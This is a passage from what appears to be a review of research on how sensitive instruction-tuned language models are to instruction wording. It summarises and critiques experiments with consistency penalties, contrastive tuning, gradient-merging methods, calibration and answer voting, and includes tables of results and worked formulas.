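Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages. All three had already gone through general instruction tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of further, task-specific tuning. For each test query, a keyword search supplied 100 passages, and the model ranked them by how much more probability it assigned to "Relevant" than to "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top.

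GPT-5.5 drafted ten paraphrases of the task for the test, and Choi checked them by hand. None was identical to a training instruction. Sensitivity here means the standard deviation of a model's scores across the ten paraphrases.

Choi trained separate copies of each model on a short instruction and on a detailed one, with three runs each. The short one asks only whether the passage answers the query. The detailed one adds a strict definition, under which a passage that merely shares the query's topic is irrelevant. Choi repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the sensitivities were:

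| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the short instruction | Tuned on the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |

Before tuning, the smallest Qwen3 model was about seven times as sensitive to wording as the largest. Tuning cut the sensitivity of the two smaller models by 54 to 71 percent, whichever training instruction Choi used. The smallest model improved most on the paraphrases where it had scored lowest. With the short training instruction, its score on one of these rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while its score on its best paraphrase rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

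A model can therefore become less sensitive to wording on a task after seeing only one wording of it, perhaps because it learns the task well enough to rely less on the instruction. This is consistent with the results of Aissi and colleagues, whose models often failed on new formulations of text games after training on a single formulation. Their formulations changed the layout of the whole prompt, while Choi's paraphrases changed only the instruction.

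The choice of training instruction mattered for Qwen3-8B. Neither the fall after the short instruction nor the rise after the detailed one was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between them was (0.0103, 95 percent confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it had the same sign in all three runs. A third instruction, also stricter and longer than the short one, gave nearly the same difference. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction that could be due to chance, and Mistral-7B showed none.

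Choi does not identify the cause, since the three instructions differ in both length and strictness. After training on the detailed instruction, Qwen3-8B scored between 0.729 and 0.746 on seven of the ten paraphrases. Its lowest score, 0.690, was on a one-line question asking whether the passage answers the query, down from 0.702 before tuning. Perhaps the model had learned to rely on the detailed instruction's definition and did worse without it, though scores on this paraphrase also varied the most between runs.

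Every Qwen3 model's average score rose with both instructions, so a developer looking only at averages would have missed the difference in steadiness. The sensitivity measure, like others based on whole-test scores, also doesn't detect changes in individual answers that cancel each other out.

Choi also tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether products match a shopping query. When the model wrote its answers, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 before tuning to 0.0141 with one training instruction and 0.0171 with another. Under likelihood scoring, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with the first instruction and 0.0138 with the second. Bad formatting cannot explain this, because 99.8 percent of the written answers were valid labels.

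These differences are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. The ten test wordings also included the training instructions. The model trained on the first instruction scored 70.3 percent with that wording and no more than 68.3 percent with any other. Without that wording, the standard deviation of the average scores would have fallen after tuning, from about 0.012 to 0.008. For the model trained on the other instruction, the standard deviation still rises when its training wording is excluded.

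### Models tuned on about a thousand examples

These experiments do not show how sensitive a general assistant is to wording after training on about a thousand curated examples. Choi used ten times as many, all for one task, and Sadrieh used more than 400,000. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA with only one wording of each prompt.

Training on a set like LIMA might make a model less sensitive to wording, because the set gives it no fixed template to depend on. But it might not, because a thousand examples can include only a few ways of asking for any one thing, and Sadrieh's results suggest that covering the wordings people use accounts for much of the benefit.

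Alpaca offers limited evidence, because its instructions are nearly all different too. In Sun and colleagues' tests, new wordings hurt the Alpaca models more than the Flan-T5 models, so using a different wording for nearly every example was evidently not enough to make a model insensitive to wording. But the two groups started from different base models, so the training data may not explain the gap.

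A direct test would tune separate copies of one base model on LIMA, a large varied set, and a thousand examples that share a few templates, using the same number of updates for each. Researchers would give every model several paraphrases of each request, repeat the runs to measure chance variation, and compare the answers to each request. Comparing the two small sets would show the effect of variety at a fixed size, and comparing LIMA with the large set would show whether more data further reduces sensitivity to wording.

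## Methods that reduce inconsistent answers

Developers can train a model to treat paraphrases alike, or leave its weights unchanged and correct for the wording each time it is used. Most training methods add a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases to the usual loss. These methods brought modest gains in the studies that introduced them, but in a controlled comparison on held-out tasks they rarely beat mixing several wordings into the training data.

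### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun and colleagues followed their tests of unfamiliar wordings with a remedy. They sampled 1,000 tasks from the Alpaca data and 986 examples from the Flan collection, and had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions. Each training batch contained one example with its original instruction and copies of it with paraphrased ones. The loss had two parts:

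$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions under the original instruction and under a paraphrase. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

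Suppose the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 under the original instruction, but 0.6 and 0.4 under the paraphrase. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx0.23$. It would be zero for identical predictions, so reducing it brings the two predictions closer.

The researchers kept the model's own weights fixed. They trained only a prefix, a series of vectors that the model reads before the prompt as if they were extra tokens, although they don't correspond to any words. To find out which part of the method mattered, they also tried training all the weights and leaving out the KL term. The accuracy on BIG-bench tasks, in percent, was:

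| Training | Alpaca-7B, familiar wordings | Alpaca-7B, new wordings | Flan-T5-3B, familiar wordings | Flan-T5-3B, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.6 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
| All weights | 44.4 | 42.1 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| All weights, with KL term | 45.6 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 43.1 |
| Prefix | 47.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 52.1 |
| Prefix, with KL term | 47.9 | 46.6 | 55.9 | 53.7 |

The full method cut Alpaca's gap between familiar and new wordings from 4.7 points to 1.3, and Flan-T5's from 4.2 to 2.2. Training a prefix on the paraphrases without the KL term brought almost no improvement, so the term was essential. Training all the weights made both models worse and lowered Flan-T5's score on new wordings by almost ten points. Training on such a small dataset may have damaged skills the models had learned from far more data.

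Sun and colleagues suggest that the method works by bringing the model's internal representations of new instructions closer to those of familiar ones. The evidence for this is thin. Flan-T5 improved by 4.2 percent on yes-or-no questions, where the average distance between the two fell from 30.1 to 27.9, but by no more than 0.4 percent on anything else. On question answering, accuracy rose slightly even though the distance grew.

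Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), which Qiang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a similar penalty. As Sadrieh describes it, PPCL averages the model's predictions over the tokens of the answer, then compares the averages for two wordings using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

This gives the same value whichever wording comes first, so neither has to serve as the reference. In the example above, the value is about 0.06.

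Both penalties can miss inconsistencies because, during training, the model always sees the correct answer up to the current token, even if it would have started differently by itself. Two wordings can therefore look consistent in training but lead to different answers when the model generates the whole answer itself.

### Matching internal representations

Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) applies its penalty to hidden states instead of predictions. The idea resembles the contrastive loss that Aissi and colleagues used for text games. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, paired each training example with a copy that had a different wording of the instruction, and with other examples that had the same instruction but a different input and answer. The loss pulls the hidden state $h$ of the original example towards that of the reworded copy, $h^+$, and away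 from those of the other examples, $h_j^-$:

$$L_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is set to 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If an example has a similarity of 0.9 to its reworded copy and 0.8 to a single other example, the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

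The choice of contrasting examples affects how robust the model becomes. When Yan and colleagues used examples from other tasks, the loss fell quickly but robustness barely improved, because the model already represented different tasks differently. Examples with the same instruction gave it something harder to learn.

They trained Alpaca in this way on 52,000 entries from 25 of the FLAN datasets, and trained another copy on the same data without the contrastive term. The test covered ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with six new instructions of each kind per dataset. The average accuracy was:

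| Test instructions | Ordinary tuning | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Altered characters | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Replaced words | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 2.5 percent, while the gains in this table average 2.9 points. The smallest gain is on proper paraphrases, so CoIN helped more with damaged instructions than with the rewording people do naturally.

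The gains also differed by task. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising whether two sentences mean the same, but by less than two points on sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On grammar, the standard deviation across instructions fell from 9.2 to 3.9 points. Yan and colleagues point out that a loss that groups texts by meaning may directly help a model recognise paraphrases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting better at those tasks, rather than from it responding more consistently to reworded instructions.

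The test used new instructions for tasks the model had trained on. The researchers chose this design to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of a new task. The test therefore doesn't show whether the benefit extends to tasks the model hasn't seen.

### A comparison on held-out tasks

Sadrieh compared PPCL, CoIN and plain mixtures of wordings on the same four base models and the held-out tasks from his template experiments. The plain mixtures used the ordinary loss and differed only in how they arranged the wordings. One shuffled everything, another used one template per batch (the schedule from PAFT), and a third put all the wordings of an example in the same batch. Two further methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, are Sadrieh's own.

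The table gives the average ROUGE-L score, multiplied by 100, with the conditional local variance in brackets (lower is steadier). The first row averages the results of three models, each trained on one template per dataset, with a different template for each model.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 48.2 (0.128) | 51.7 (0.136) | 63.4 (0.036) | 53.6 (0.032) |
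| Shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 54.8 (0.124) | 65.8 (0.031) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| One template per batch | 54.0 (0.115) | 53.9 (0.124) | 64.9 (0.029) | 58.0 (0.033) |
| All wordings in one batch | 50.4 (0.119) | 54.7 (0.111) | 64.0 (0.034) | 56.1 (0.034) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (0.124) | 51.1 (0.143) | 65.5 (0.022) | 56.9 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 51.0 (0.119) | 54.5 (0.130) | 64.3 (0.035) | 59.4 (0.030) |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (0.067) | 54.1 (0.056) | 64.3 (0.026) | 55.0 (0.034) |
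| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 (0.063) | 54.0 (0.056) | 63.7 (0.029) | 54.6 (0.033) |

Shuffling gave the best average on three of the four models, and neither PPCL nor CoIN beat it on any of them. PPCL had a lower variance than shuffling only on Llama3.1-8B, and CoIN only on Qwen3-8B. According to the thesis, PPCL scored highest on every measure for Llama3.1-8B, but in the reported results it was best only in variance and in the score with the worst template. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse than training on the first template alone.

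Sadrieh chose PPCL's penalty weight from short runs on one model and took CoIN's settings from the original paper, so both methods might do better with more tuning. Any improvement would still have to be large enough to justify the extra computation and more complicated batches, which shuffling doesn't require.

### Why the penalties did not carry over

PPCL trains a model to reduce divergence between wordings, and on new examples from the training datasets it gave both Llama models the lowest divergence of any method. The smaller model's divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.032 after shuffling. On the held-out tasks, its divergence was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.084 after shuffling, so it had learned to answer consistently on the tasks and wordings in its training data but not in general.

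A different problem with CoIN is that a model can minimize the loss by grouping examples by answer and ignoring the instruction. CoIN computes its loss from the hidden state after the last token of the answer, and an original example has the same answer as its reworded copy but a different answer from the contrasting examples.

Sadrieh's measurements fit this explanation. He compared the cosine similarity of hidden states for two wordings of one example with that for two different examples. After the answer, CoIN produced a difference of almost 0.8 between the two in both small models. At the end of the prompt, before the model has an answer, the difference was 0.21 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen.

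He then moved the loss to the end of the prompt. The difference there rose to 0.61 in both models, but Llama's average score stayed about the same, Qwen's fell by 4.4 points, and neither became steadier. Making a model represent equivalent prompts more similarly is evidently not enough to make its answers agree.

A contrastive loss improved Aissi and colleagues' results on new prompt formulations. However, they trained and tested their models on the same kind of game, and Yan and colleagues also tested on familiar tasks, so the benefit may depend on the tasks being familiar.

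### When wordings pull in different directions

Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE change how the optimiser combines the gradients from different wordings. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples. The gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57 percent of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 63 percent in Llama3.1-8B. This conflict was strongest in the early layers.

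These percentages overstate the conflict. With five wordings, about the average in this experiment, completely random signs would disagree at least once on 94 percent of parameters. The gradients in the small Llama model had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed broadly the same way. Their mean was about a fifth shorter than the individual gradients. This is almost exactly what geometry predicts, since the mean of $k=5$ equally long gradients with average similarity $c=0.54$ keeps a fraction $\sqrt{(1+(k-1)c)/k}\approx0.80$ of their length. The lost length therefore reflects the same partial agreement and isn't separate evidence of harm.

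Prompt-TIES tries to avoid the cancellation in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20 percent of the entries in each wording's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries that have the same sign as the total.

For example, if five wordings give a parameter the values 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2, ordinary averaging gives 1. Their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the three positive values and gets 2.67. Prompt-DARE differs in the first step, where it drops 20 percent of the entries at random and scales up the rest.

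In the two small models, these methods roughly halved the variance compared with ordinary training on the same kind of batch. Compared with shuffling, they lowered the average score by less than a point in Qwen3-0.6B, but in Llama3.2-1B they lowered it by 2.2 points with Prompt-TIES and 4.1 with Prompt-DARE. The advantage mostly disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because updates to its small correction matrices may not line up well enough to merge entry by entry. But both large models were trained with LoRA and both small ones with full fine-tuning, so model size could also be the reason.

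Even the result for small models needs confirmation. Under likelihood scoring, ordinary training on all wordings in one batch gave Llama3.2-1B a variance of 0.170, compared with 0.151 for Prompt-TIES and 0.163 for Prompt-DARE. For Qwen3-0.6B, all three were about 0.064. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can miss changes in what a model writes, but a method that really halved the effect of wording would probably reduce this variance more. His significance tests resampled the test questions, not the training runs, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ.

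### Training a model to check itself

A model can also learn to check for inconsistency before it answers. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the paraphrase leads to the same option.

The questions came from four existing datasets, and two commercial models each wrote a paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered all three versions of each question with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the questions for which the model answered only one or two of the three versions correctly in all eight orders. He divided the remaining 10,274 of 31,610 questions into training, validation and test sets.

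His measure of consistency, XParaCon, is

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{STD}_i\right)$$

where $\text{STD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three versions of question $i$. Higher values mean more consistent results, and each extra point means that the average deviation has halved. A score of 2.19, for example, corresponds to an average deviation of 0.22. The results, with accuracy in percent, were:

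| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | XParaCon before | XParaCon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| | Mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 2.66 | 2.85 |
| | Mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| | Mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.49 | 4.86 |

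Consistency improved in five of the six cases. The gains were largest for Llama, but they probably overstate the effect because the test contains only questions that the untuned Llama model had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on them. The tuned models were also compared only with untuned ones. Comparing them with a model trained on the same questions without the paraphrase check would show how much the check contributes.

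The paper claims that small tuned models become about as consistent as much larger ones, but the tuned Llama model's 2.63 on general knowledge is well below the 70-billion-parameter version's 3.22. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B beat a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it had already done so before tuning.

### Rewarding consistency through reinforcement learning

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that consistency should itself be a training goal. A company's customers should get the same account of a warranty, and its new employees the same explanation of company policy, however they phrase the question. The researchers point out that neither using a low temperature nor giving the model reference documents guarantees this.

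Their method uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and the training program scores each one against the group. If $R_k$ is the reward for answer $k$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Here the group contained answers to two equivalent prompts, and the reward combined two terms:

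$$R=\alpha H+\beta F,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer's text, which is high when the text uses many different symbols fairly evenly. Prabhune and colleagues treat it as a measure of how informative an answer is. $F$ is high when the answers to the two prompts have similar entropy.

However, answers with similar entropy can differ in content. "Buy shares and sell bonds" and "buy bonds and sell shares" contain the same words, so their entropy is identical, and the reward would score this opposite advice as perfectly consistent.

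The prompts differed in whether the person was male or female, for example by ending with "I am a boy" or "I am a girl", so the experiment tests equal treatment rather than consistency across ordinary paraphrases.

The results are weak even on the study's own measure. Llama-3.2-1B's job advice had an average entropy of 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. But the original difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.07$), nor was the difference for investment advice ($p=0.16$). Of the 51 individual questions, three showed a significant difference before training and two after it, about as many as chance would produce. The model therefore had little inconsistency of this kind to remove. A reward that compared the recommendations themselves would test the idea better.

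### Leaving the weights alone

Many developers use a model they can't retrain. Sadrieh surveys methods for this situation and describes calibration, prompt search and combining answers.

Calibration corrects a model's tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the input. In contextual calibration, the developer replaces the input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and measures the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose a sentiment prompt gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when there is no review. A simple correction divides later probabilities by these numbers and rescales the results to sum to 1. A review that scored 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative" would then score 0.39 and 0.61, changing the answer to "negative".

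This takes little work, since the developer estimates the correction only once for each prompt. But it requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of answers, so it suits classification better than open-ended requests. Batch calibration estimates the tendency from the average prediction over a batch of real inputs. If the batch is lopsided, for example because nine reviews in ten are positive, the method may treat this as a bias and push correct answers towards "negative". A third version corrects for the model's tendency to pick particular option letters, which it estimates by reordering the options of a few questions.

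Prompt search looks for a wording that the model handles well. One method, COPLE, swaps individual words in the instruction and tests the effect on sample tasks. Another, BATprompt, deliberately damages the input and has the model revise the prompt until it works despite the damage. Developers have to repeat the search for each new task, and it helps only when they control the prompt. Even then, the best wording often differs between questions, as Sadrieh's interaction fractions showed.

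A program can reduce inconsistency by sending the model several wordings of a request and taking the majority answer, or by weighting the answers by how reliable each wording seems. If a model had a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly in any wording, and its errors were independent across wordings, a majority vote over five wordings would be right about 84 percent of the time. In practice, the model often gets the same question wrong in several wordings, so the benefit is smaller.

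Voting can also make matters worse. If the chance of a right answer were 40 percent per wording, the majority would be right only 32 percent of the time. And it works best when answers are short enough to match, because five different essays have no obvious majority. (Self-consistency, a well-known method, also takes a vote, but over several answers to one prompt. It reduces the effect of random sampling, not of wording.)

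Voting across five wordings takes about five times as much computation per request as using one. Retraining takes more computation at the start but adds none to later requests, and Sadrieh's runs with several templates took six to ten hours each. Retraining is therefore likely to take less computation overall for a busy service that controls its model, while voting makes sense for occasional decisions where a mistake would be serious. Voting doesn't change the model, so its sensitivity returns as soon as the developer stops voting across wordings.

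### Consistent but wrong

A penalty for disagreement is zero if a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording. Sadrieh examined the six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, on which the small Llama model's answers had varied most after shuffled training. The version trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer across all seven templates on four of the six questions, and one of those four answers was wrong.

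Scores on the usual measures can improve after such a change. A question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the conditional local variance, so the average may fall. XParaCon keeps such questions, but a model that got every question wrong would have a deviation of zero and an infinite score.

Choi's mathematics results show that a more consistent model can be less accurate. Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B more consistent but cut its accuracy by more than five points. Before tuning, Mistral-7B was more consistent than Llama but answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with three quarters for Llama. Tuning made Mistral more accurate and slightly less consistent. This can happen when a model starts to answer hard questions correctly in some wordings but not all, and most users would prefer that to wrong answers in every wording.

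Prabhune and colleagues support their argument for consistency partly with legal cases, including one in which a British Columbia tribunal found liability for false information from a chatbot. But the fault in that case was that the information was false, and giving it to every customer would have harmed more people. Consistency does make errors easier to find, because a developer who tests a single wording will find an error that occurs in every wording but can easily miss one that appears only when a customer phrases the question differently.
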